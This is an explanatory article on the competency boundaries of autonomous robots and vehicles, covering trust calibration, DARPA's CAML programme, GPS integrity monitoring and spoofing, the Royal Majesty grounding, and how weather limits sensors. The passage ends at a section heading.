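# Competency Boundaries of Sensors, Planners and Actuators, and Showing Them to Users

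## What a competency boundary is, and why users might be shown it

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery robot, survey drone or self-driving car, that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Its sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own state. Its planners, which are computer programs, use those measurements to choose what to do next, and its actuators, such as motors, brakes and grippers, carry out the choice. Each part works well under some conditions and poorly under others. A part's competency boundary is the limit of the conditions under which it performs to a stated standard, and the whole machine has such a boundary too. Engineers want to know where these boundaries lie, and researchers who study how people work with machines want to know whether users do better when they can see them.

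A robot carries a parcel along a street and into an office building. On the street, a satellite receiver gives its position to within a few metres, the planner picks a route along the pavement, and the wheels follow it. Inside, the roof and walls block or distort the satellite signals, so the position may be badly wrong or missing. No part has broken, and the planner still computes routes as well as before, but it now starts from the wrong place, so the wheels follow its route toward a wall. The receiver crossed its competency boundary at the door. The robot as a whole also crossed its own there, unless it can find its position another way, such as by matching a laser scan against a floor plan.

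Planners and actuators have limits too. A planner that has ample time to find a route on a quiet pavement may run out of time in a crowded lobby. Wheels that grip dry concrete may slip on wet marble. A dispatcher in a control room who sees only a dot on a map may be unable to tell these problems apart, and may not notice them until the parcel fails to arrive.

### Competence depends on the task, the context and the standard

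Whether the robot is good at finding its position depends on where it is, what the position is for and how precise it must be. An error of five metres is small enough for finding the right street but too large for finding the right door.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. An agent *A* (the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions) works in a context *C* (the physical setting, hardware, weather and traffic) and produces outcomes *O*. An evaluator has a standard Σ for what counts as good enough, such as a maximum delivery time or an acceptable share of damaged goods. The evaluator applies an indicator function, *I*(· | *C*, *A*, Σ), which compares the outcomes with the standard for that agent in that context. Competence is the degree to which the agent can meet the standard, so competence can change when any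 of these elements changes, even if the software stays the same.

Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. One could describe the truck broadly, as able to drive safely in the city with heavy loads in hot, humid weather. A narrower description is that it can avoid the gang over a range of 80 kilometres, with 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at no more than 50 kilometres per hour, while the roadside sensors that track the gang stay between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. This description states a boundary that a dispatcher can check today's delivery against, whereas the broad one averages over the conditions. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich (2021), in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, likewise hold that proficiency is meaningful only relative to things such as the goals of the task.

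Israelsen and colleagues study decision-making software, so they count only the software as the agent and classify a failing sensor as a change of context. This is reasonable for studying planners, but someone working out why a robot is stuck in a lobby will want to treat the sensors and actuators as parts with their own competency boundaries.

A system can also succeed outside its competency boundary. Israelsen and colleagues point out that when a design assumption fails, the chance of success changes, often drastically, but does not fall to zero. The doughnut truck, for example, could still succeed if the gang's motorcycles break down. One good run outside the boundary is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is misplaced.

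A single reliability figure is therefore a poor guide. BAE Systems, a defence company, has built a monitoring program called MindfuL that produces statements about what a machine learning system can do. Defence Online printed two samples. In one, a system has steered around obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry conditions with accuracy above 99 percent. In the other, a system has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80 percent accuracy. If both samples described the same system, its overall success rate would be about 97 percent, but a person who sent it out in the rain should expect it to fail about one time in five.

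The reason is simple arithmetic. The overall success rate is the rate in each condition, *r*(*c*), weighted by how often that condition came up, *p*(*c*):

overall rate = Σ *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*), summed over all conditions *c*

If half of the runs had been in rain, the same system would have scored about 90 percent. The average depends on the mix of weather during testing as much as on the system, so a user who operates it in a different mix should expect a different result.

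### Trust, reliance and calibration

What a person does with a robot may not match their attitude toward it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which includes using the machine, checking it or overriding it. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

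Circumstances often prevent people from using automation they trust. Lee and See give the example of operators who intend to use the automation but have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. This matters when testing a confidence display (any signal that shows users the system's estimate of how well it will perform), because a display could change what people do without changing how much trust they report, or the other way around.

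Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. As a result, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability "distrust", but "undertrust" is probably the better word, since a person can make too little use of a machine without actively suspecting it. Their example is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so gave up some of the benefit.

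Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. If an operator expects the system that succeeds 97 percent of the time to do so in all weather, they are right on average, but they overtrust it in rain, where it succeeds 80 percent of the time, and slightly undertrust it in sunshine. Lee and See have terms for what is missing. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This operator's trust has none, because it stays the same when capability drops sharply. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment and from one situation to the next. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions separately rather than the system as a whole. A dispatcher with high functional specificity could distrust the parcel robot's satellite receiver indoors and still trust its wheels.

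To adjust trust this finely, people need the right information at the right time. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task, and each supports a different decision:

- Before a delivery, the dispatcher can send the robot, wait for better conditions or choose another machine.
- During the delivery, news of a closed road or a weak satellite signal can prompt the dispatcher to reroute the robot or take control.
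- After the delivery, the record can show whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade.

A good forecast before departure does not replace a warning at the door, because the forecast may rest on the assumption that the recipient would come out to the street.

### The case for showing the boundary

One reason to show users the boundary, rather than let them learn it from experience, is that experience with people misleads us about machines. When we see a person do something well, we can usually guess what else they can do. Israelsen and colleagues argue that this ability does not carry over to autonomous systems, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. A robot that crosses a busy road without trouble may fail to navigate an empty corridor, and a newcomer who saw it cross the road would have no reason to expect that.

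The user may also have less information than the machine. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an operator at a command centre and a ground robot at a distant site. The robot's sensors detect the local obstacles in detail, but the radio link may be too slow to send everything back. The operator can let the robot drive itself or take over by remote control. A short statement of how well the robot is likely to do takes almost no bandwidth and is directly relevant to that choice.

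There is also some reason to think machines can produce such statements. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, compare the idea to a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines noisy measurements into a running estimate of a quantity such as position. The filter also computes the likely size of the error in each estimate. This error estimate is trustworthy if engineers have tuned the filter correctly and checked it against real data. Israelsen and Ahmed want something similar for a robot's decisions.

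The argument for showing users a competency boundary assumes that they can act on the information, which is true of an operator with a remote control but much less so of a passenger without a steering wheel. It also assumes that the information is correct, and Israelsen and colleagues concede that this is generally difficult to tell. A display that shows high confidence when the system is outside its competency boundary could be worse than no display, because it would encourage users to rely on the system when they shouldn't. Whether displays help is therefore partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence that they do. In an online experiment by Conlon and colleagues, teams failed less often when a simulated robot gave an informed forecast before each task.

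### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed a display that would cover each stage of an autonomous system's work. Their paper, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*, appeared in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans and machines work together. Other researchers were also interested in the topic around that time, and a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, included papers on robots that pick parts from bins, adaptive flight control and military uses.

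Later papers only outline the proposal. According to Conlon and colleagues, it combined a sensing-optimization/verification-action (SOVA) model, which represents the system's self-confidence, with a Trust Annunciator Panel, which displays it to an operator. Their summary does not describe the panel's layout or scale, or mention any trial with operators.

"Self-confidence" is a technical term here and implies no feelings. Conlon and colleagues explain it as the agent's belief in its ability to meet its mission goals. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) defines it more fully, including uncertainty about the world, the machine's own state, and its ability to reason and act. The survey also describes self-confidence as a machine's assessment of its own "competency boundaries".

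The stages of the SOVA model match the parts of the parcel robot fairly well. The receiver and cameras handle sensing. The planner handles optimization and verification by looking for a good course of action and checking it. The motors and wheels handle action. A panel for the robot might have one reading per stage, much like the annunciator panel in an aircraft cockpit, where labelled lights each show the condition of one system. At the office door, the sensing reading would drop while the action reading stayed high. The dispatcher would then know that taking over the steering by camera could work, since the wheels are fine. If the wheels were slipping on wet marble, the action reading would drop instead, and steering by camera would not help much. A single score for the whole robot could be equally low in both cases.

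The original reasons for showing boundaries to operators are also known mainly from later papers. Israelsen and Ahmed describe the reporting strategy as a way to pass on an expert designer's judgement of how reliable and suitable a system is for a task, given variations in the task and environment. This is a sensible reason for a display, because the designer knows that the receiver fails indoors, but the dispatcher may not know this, and the designer will not be in the control room when the question comes up.

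In the 2015 approach, as Israelsen and Ahmed describe it, experts had to assign the self-confidence values in advance for every scenario the system could encounter. This requirement is the main objection, because the number of scenarios grows very quickly. With ten relevant conditions (light, rain, crowding, floor surface and so on) and three levels of each, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, and each would need a value for every stage. Israelsen and colleagues also divide the factors that affect a machine's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not, and no expert can assign a value to a scenario in the second group.

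This objection seems less serious for some sensors than it sounds. An engineer can write a rule such as "low confidence whenever the receiver tracks too few satellites" in an afternoon, and it covers a huge number of scenarios. The objection is much stronger for planners, because the difficulty of a task depends on how the route, the obstacles and the time available combine. For planners, Israelsen, Ahmed and their colleagues would replace the expert's table with scores that the machine computes from its own planning process. People would still have to set the standard, and the scores would depend on how well the machine's model fits the world.

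### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

Learned components make the expert's job harder. An engineer can often predict from physics where a satellite receiver will fail, but a neural network gets its abilities from training data, and nobody writes down the conditions under which those abilities hold. In January 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, launched the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) to work on this problem. The programme aimed to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and express it in a form people can easily understand.

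DARPA's launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives an example from programme manager Jiangying Zhou. A rider has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. According to Zhou, this information lets the rider make an informed choice.

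It is a good example, partly because the choice is harder than it looks. If the 99 percent comes from nearly 100 independent trials with one error, the true accuracy is very likely above 94 percent, and the less experienced car is still the better choice. If it comes from ten trials without an error, the true accuracy could be below 70 percent. A rider who hears only "fewer than 100" cannot tell these cases apart. Riders need to know the number of trials as well as the accuracy, and most would need help combining the two.

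DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a summary of the call for proposals, sets out four areas of work. Researchers were to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they encountered and summarise a system's behaviour as strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". They were then to combine the two into "competency statements" for users and demonstrate the results on military platforms. The plan allowed three years for research and one for demonstrations. SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems won contracts totalling $20.9 million. Keller, in *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, reported that the contractors would also demonstrate their work on their own platforms.

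BAE Systems delivered its MindfuL software in July 2020, the programme's first milestone according to BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020). Julia Filiberti, a scientist at the company, explained the method in Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020). The software sorts the features of past environments into topics such as "dark" or "rain" and stores how well the learning system performed in each. In use, it reads the same sensor data as the learning system and computes how much the current scene differs from the stored ones. If the difference is statistically significant, the software alerts the operator and sometimes recommends taking manual control.

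Filiberti added that the software could detect degraded sensors, because data from a damaged sensor makes a familiar place look new. That is useful, but it also means that an operator can't tell from an unfamiliar-scene alert alone whether the environment is strange or the lens is dirty. These problems need different remedies, which is an argument for keeping the stages separate, as the 2015 panel was meant to do.

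*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), by two BAE Systems researchers, gives the clearest published numbers, from the programme's second year. The researchers generated 80,000 images of simulated driving in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and used half of them to train a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles. An obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre. A second system predicted how the network would behave and how well it would perform. It identified more than 95 percent of the conditions that affected the network's competence, and when it had to name the one strategy the network would use, it was right 90 percent of the time.

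For anyone building a display, Planer and Sierchio's most interesting result is fidelity, their measure of how often the network's performance fell within the predicted range. Fidelity was 99 percent with the full detail of the learned conditions and 80 percent with a high-level summary over only a few combinations of conditions. People need the summary because nobody can read the full set while driving, but here it was much less accurate. The images were simulated, and Planer and Sierchio do not state whether the scores come from images outside the training set. They report no test with users.

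*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, SRI International, 2022) addresses the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error. The paper's tools group an agent's runs by patterns in its behaviour to find the conditions that control its competence, then estimate which elements of the task most affect what the agent does. The results are meant to help people decide when to intervene and where the agent needs more training.

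DARPA and its contractors often described the goal as increasing trust. Filiberti, for example, said that alerts about unfamiliar environments "increase transparency and build trust". But if an alert works, the operator should trust the system less in that environment, at least for the moment. Both can be true if accurate warnings lead people to trust a machine more in general. Testing that would require studying users, because measuring how well a monitor predicts a neural network's behavior doesn't show how much people trust the machine.

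The planned demonstrations on military platforms could have provided some evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's March 2023 entry, *CAML*, names Lael Rudd as the project's lead and restates its aims. DARPA's own page, also titled *CAML*, now lists the programme as complete. Neither includes any results, so it is unclear from them whether the demonstrations took place or what operators thought of the competency statements.

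## Satellite positioning: how a receiver tests its own fix

A pilot flying in cloud cannot check a doubtful position by looking out of the window, so aviation needs receivers that can detect their own failures. Since about 1990, aircraft receivers have used receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks a position using the same satellite signals that produced it. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines integrity as how far users can trust the information to be correct, including whether they get a timely warning when they should not use it. A receiver that is accurate nearly all the time still has poor integrity if its rare large errors come without a warning.

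### From distances to a position

Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent its signal. The receiver measures the signal's travel time and multiplies it by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap, however, and a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance. The measured distance ρ to satellite *i* is therefore

ρ<sub>*i*</sub> = (distance from satellite *i* to the receiver) + *c* × (clock error) + ε<sub>*i*</sub>

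where *c* is the speed of light and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is whatever error remains. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, the 24 satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) keep at least five in view from anywhere in the world.

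That assumes an open sky. Roofs and walls can weaken, block or reflect the signals. A signal that bounces off a wall 15 metres behind the robot can travel up to 30 metres further, which makes the satellite seem that much too far away. Tall buildings also leave only a strip of sky, and when the visible satellites are bunched together, small distance errors can turn into large position errors. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) gives the example of a one-metre error that shifts the position by two metres if it comes from one satellite and by half a metre if it comes from another.

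The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) used a typical distance error of 8.3 metres for receivers that use one frequency and 4.3 metres for those that use two. The figure was 33 metres with the deliberate degradation that the US military applied to civilian signals until 2000. The worst errors are hard to infer from typical ones, though. *Integrity* (2022), by Swift Navigation, a company that sells positioning technology, describes positions that are within five centimetres about two-thirds of the time but occasionally tens of metres off, especially in cities.

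### What spare readings can do

Suppose the parcel robot is on a straight street and needs to know only how far along it is. Several beacons each give it a reading of that distance, with a typical error of 3 metres. The distance is the only unknown, so one reading is enough to find the robot's position and any others are spare.

Two beacons give readings of 50 and 53 metres. The robot takes the average, 51.5 metres. The residuals, each reading minus the estimate, are −1.5 and +1.5 metres. Now a reflection adds 27 metres to the second beacon's signal, and the readings become 50 and 80. The average is 65 and the residuals are −15 and +15. The large residuals show that something is wrong, but the robot can't tell which reading is bad.

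A third beacon reads 52 metres. The robot can now leave out each reading in turn and see whether the other two agree:

| Reading left out | Remaining readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 and 52 | 28 metres |
| 52 | 50 and 80 | 30 metres |
| 80 | 50 and 52 | 2 metres |

The other two readings agree only when the robot leaves out the 80, so it discards that reading and settles on 51 metres. One spare reading let the robot detect the fault, and a second let it isolate the faulty reading.

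A real receiver has four unknowns, so it needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty one. The FAA notes that a barometric altimeter can replace one of the satellites. The National Research Council calculated how often a receiver could detect and identify a faulty satellite during approaches at six US cities, assuming 21 working satellites, a single-frequency receiver and no deliberate degradation of the signal. The receiver could detect the fault 94.7 percent of the time but identify the satellite only 68 percent of the time. With an altimeter, the figures rose to 99.1 and 91.1 percent.

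The leave-one-out method works if at most one reading is bad. If the third beacon's signal had bounced off the same wall and given a reading of 82 metres, the robot would have kept 80 and 82 and thrown away the 50, which was the only good reading.

### The threshold and the protection level

Readings never agree perfectly, so the designer has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Borre (2009), in *GPS Easy Suite II*, sets out the general calculation. The receiver collects its *m* measurements in a vector *b* and describes the satellite geometry with a matrix *A*. It finds the position and clock error *x̂* that fit best, and the residuals are

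*ê* = *b* − *A x̂*

The receiver declares a fault when its test statistic, the overall size of the residuals ‖*ê*‖, exceeds a threshold. Designers set the threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept, using a chi-square distribution with *m* − 4 degrees of freedom (the number of spare measurements).

In the two-beacon example, the difference between the readings can serve as the test statistic. Each reading has a typical error of 3 metres, so the difference has a typical size of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 metres. If the designer accepts one false alarm in 1,000 checks, the threshold is about 14 metres, so a difference of 3 metres passes and one of 30 metres fails.

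Passing the test does not make the position right, because a fault can be too small to trigger it. The protection level is a bound on how wrong the position could be when the readings have passed. Following the steps in Navipedia, the two-beacon robot would compute it like this:

1. A fault of 14 metres in one reading would just reach the threshold. It would shift the average by 7 metres, so the position error is half the test statistic. This ratio is the *slope*.
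2. Random error in the readings can hide a larger fault. For the test to miss no more than one fault in 1,000, the calculation must allow for a fault 13.1 metres above the threshold, or about 27 metres. That shifts the average by 13.5 metres.
3. The average also has random error of its own. Covering all but one case in 1,000 adds another 6.6 metres.

protection level = slope × (threshold + allowance for hidden faults) + allowance for random error = ½ × (14 + 13.1) + 6.6 ≈ 20 metres

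When nothing is wrong, the robot's average is typically about 2 metres off. The protection level is roughly ten times that error because it also covers faults that the test might miss.

Each real satellite has its own slope, and the receiver uses the steepest because any satellite might be the faulty one. The slopes depend only on where the satellites and the receiver are, so software can predict them. The FAA requires pilots who rely on basic GPS in instrument flight to plan for predicted gaps in RAIM. They can use other navigation equipment, change the route, delay departure or cancel the flight. If the receiver warns them in flight that RAIM has failed, they must actively monitor another means of navigation.

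### The alert limit and the four cases

A protection level of 20 metres is good enough only if it is below the operation's alert limit, which is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) describes the protection level as a circle around the aircraft containing every place it might be, and the alert limit as a wider circle around that. An alarm goes off when the inner circle grows to meet the outer one.

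The National Research Council gives alert limits of 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near an airport and 0.3 (about 560 metres) for an approach without precise vertical guidance. RAIM had to detect at least 99.9 percent of satellite faults that would exceed the limit, with no more than one alarm in 500 hours. Current equipment uses the same limits, according to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*. Cars need far tighter limits, and Swift Navigation's *What is an Alert Limit?* suggests 1 to 3 metres for keeping track of the lane. The parcel robot might have a limit of 25 metres for finding the right building and 3 metres for finding the door, so a protection level of 20 metres would be good enough only for finding the building.

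*Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge, 2011) argues that road and marine users do not need bounds as conservative as aviation's. Smaller bounds would let them use satellite positioning more of the time. This seems right for a robot that can stop on the pavement, though less so for a car at motorway speed.

Engineers check protection levels by putting a receiver at a spot whose position they already know. They plot the actual error against the protection level, second by second, in a chart called the Stanford diagram. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, define the regions, which give four cases:

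| Case | Relation | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | error < protection level < alert limit | The position is usable, and the bound holds |
| Unavailable | protection level > alert limit | The system warns the user off, whatever the actual error |
| Misleading information | protection level < error < alert limit | The bound is wrong, but the operation can tolerate the error |
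| Hazardously misleading information | protection level < alert limit < error | The error is dangerous, and there is no warning |

Hazardously misleading information is much worse than the nuisance of an unavailable system, because the display looks normal and the user has no reason to switch to something else.

A Stanford diagram can miss misleading information that would affect some users. It normally uses all the satellites in view, so good readings can dilute a bad one, and some users will track fewer satellites. Tossaint and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for every combination of at least four satellites, more than 17 million combinations for one day of data. They found that on one bad day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram for a test version of Europe's satellite augmentation system (which broadcasts corrections and error information to receivers) showed no misleading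 information, while the expanded diagram showed a huge number of cases. The operational system did much better, and its protection levels held for every combination at six European sites on 12 March 2006.

### Through the office door

RAIM can fail in several ways when the robot enters the building. The simplest is that the receiver loses the extra satellite readings it needs for the check. The FAA distinguishes two kinds of RAIM message. One means there are too few satellites to check the position, which may still be correct, and the other means the check found an inconsistency. A dispatcher would want to know which one applies, because a position the robot cannot check itself might still be worth checking by camera.

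A more worrying possibility is that the robot still receives enough signals but the assumptions behind the protection level no longer hold. Classic RAIM assumes one fault at a time, and it assumes that the remaining errors are random, centred on zero and of a known size. Navipedia notes that engineers usually enter this size as a fixed setting. The two-beacon robot shows what can go wrong, with invented numbers:

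- **On the street.** The typical error is 3 metres, as the setting assumes. The protection level of 20 metres is below the 25-metre limit for finding the right building, and the bound holds.
- **In the lobby, with noisier signals.** The typical error grows to 10 metres. With the correct setting, the protection level would be 67 metres and the robot would report that its position was unavailable. With the old setting, it still reports 20 metres. About a third of checks raise an alarm and the rest pass, and the actual error exceeds 20 metres about once in 200 positions.
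- **In the lobby, with a shared reflection.** The robot is at 50 metres, but both signals bounce off the same wall and read 80 and 82. They agree closely, so the test passes with a protection level of 20 metres. The actual error is 31 metres, which is hazardously misleading.

The monitor has a competency boundary of its own, and the door may be outside it. A protection level covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. Engineers who worked on the US augmentation system write in a National Academies paper that threat models, which describe the events that could cause harm, were the most important thing they needed and originally the most lacking.

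The robot therefore needs other ways to detect that it has gone indoors. It can watch for a sudden fall in the number and strength of the signals, although trees and bridges cause this too. It can check its position against a map of the building's entrances. It can also compare the satellite position with its wheel sensors. If the wheels have rolled 2 metres and the position has jumped 30 metres, the satellite position is probably wrong. Inertial units, which track movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, allow the same comparison. The FAA notes that their accuracy decays over time, so they are better at detecting a sudden jump than a slow drift. A camera or laser scanner could take over positioning indoors, but it would need its own monitor.

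### Jamming and spoofing

People also interfere with satellite signals on purpose. Jamming drowns them out with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both are fairly easy because the signals are weak and carry no authentication. According to the FAA's 2024 briefing *GPS Interference*, most devices accept whatever signals they receive.

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver loses its position. *SIB 2022-02R3*, a 2024 bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the effects of jamming as typically immediate and noticeable, and spoofing as taking crews longer to detect. RAIM is not much help against spoofing because it tests whether the readings agree with one another. A spoofer who sends a full set of signals that agree on a false position produces small residuals and a small protection level, just as the shared reflection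 did in the lobby. The FAA calls RAIM only partially effective against such signals and warns that air traffic control may be the only party able to detect the problem.

Comparing several satellite systems could help. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, explains that a receiver needs a second system to detect a consistent fault across the whole of the first. However, a spoofer could imitate both, so a source that does not depend on satellites is a better check.

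The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) found that reported jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing by 193 percent. Some of this increase may come from crews getting better at recognising spoofing, and the reports leave out any spoofing that nobody noticed. Data recorded on board aircraft don't depend on crews noticing interference, but they count only lost signals. In IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), the rate of GPS signal loss doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, with nearly all of the rise coming before 2025.

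In July 2026, EASA revised its bulletin, citing the growing severity and sophistication of both kinds of interference. On 9 November, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and in nearby airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

A false position can also damage trust in equipment that is working properly. Terrain warning systems use the aircraft's position to detect when it is about to hit the ground. EASA reported in 2024 that some pilots had responded to false "pull up" warnings with steep, uncoordinated climbs. A pilot who has heard several false warnings over one region could also easily dismiss a real one. According to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the FAA lists mistrust of flight-deck systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference.

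### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as an example of overtrust, ran aground even though its receiver had detected that it had no satellite position. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose and the receiver lost the satellites. It responded in four ways:

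- It gave a series of chirps that lasted one second in total.
- It showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, which meant that it had no satellite solution and had switched to dead reckoning.
- It marked the position data it sent to other equipment as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

Dead reckoning estimates a position from the last known one, using speed and heading. On the *Royal Majesty*, it did not account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The autopilot steered by these estimates without correcting for the drift. Its manufacturer had expected a receiver with no satellite position to send blank data, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the "invalid" mark. The map on the bridge showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned route.

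As a check, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed data, so the two positions drifted together and the alarm stayed silent. Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, provided an independent position, which was correct when the ship grounded. The autopilot could not compare the Loran-C position with the receiver's, and the NTSB concluded that an alarm based on such a comparison might have prevented the accident.

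The officers had several reasons to trust the map. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so they probably could not hear its chirps. They went there every hour to copy its coordinates onto a paper chart. They knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all testified that they had not seen either. The hourly plots always matched the map because both came from the same receiver. Earlier signal losses had usually set off the loud alarm and made the map jump, so a steady map and a quiet bridge suggested that all was well. The system had also been reliable for more than three years.

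The crew then missed signs outside the ship. On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 nautical miles from the entrance buoy, but sun glare kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

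At 10:25 that night the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. It had been without satellite positions for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

In the Stanford diagram's terms, the receiver had correctly classed its position as unavailable, but the position became hazardously misleading information when the bridge map displayed it. The NTSB called for position alarms that continue until someone silences them, and for bridge systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when they differ.

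## Cameras, lidar and learned perception

A parcel robot that loses satellite positioning at the office door can switch to a camera or a laser scanner, but these have competency boundaries too. Light, weather and dirt limit what the sensors can measure. Many robots also rely on a neural network to interpret camera images, and the network can fail on a sharp, well-lit picture of something absent from its training data.

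### What light and weather do to each sensor

A camera records the light that reaches it from the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distances, and radar uses the echoes of radio waves in a similar way. The same weather therefore affects them differently:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noisy or blurred image | Little effect, because it supplies its own light | No effect |
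| Glare | Washes out part of the image | Direct sun adds noise | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak echoes, and false ones from the droplets | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the image | Weaker echoes and some false ones | Some loss in heavy rain |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects | False echoes from the flakes | Little effect if the snow is dry |
| Dirt or slush on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks or scatters the pulses | Thin dirt does little, but wet slush can block the signal |

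Camera images are noisier in the dark because each pixel collects fewer photons. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √*N*, so the error is 1 percent with 10,000 photons and 10 percent with 100. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Glare gives pixels too much light. Each pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full it records white, whatever is in front of it.

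Fog scatters light between the object and the sensor. If the visibility is *V*, the fraction of light that gets through a distance *d* is about e<sup>−3*d*/*V*</sup>. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 percent of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo from the same object has only 5 percent of its clear-air strength. For an object 100 metres away, the camera keeps 5 percent of the contrast and the lidar echo has 0.25 percent of its clear-air strength. Lidar works much better than a camera at night, but fog can remove that advantage.

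Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, which is hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unaffected. The long wavelength also makes the picture coarse. An antenna's narrowest beam has an angle, in radians, of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the beam is about 4 metres across at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Such a radar may detect a stopped car in fog without showing which lane it is in. Combining cameras, lidar and radar helps because their boundaries differ, but none of them can detect a lane marking under snow.

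One practical way to state a sensor's boundary is to give a distance for each condition. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked the carmaker Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Whether a given distance is enough depends on speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 110 metres to stop from 110 kilometres per hour. A system that detects stopped cars at 60 metres in fog is therefore within its boundary at town speeds but well outside it at motorway speeds.

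### The boundary set by the training data

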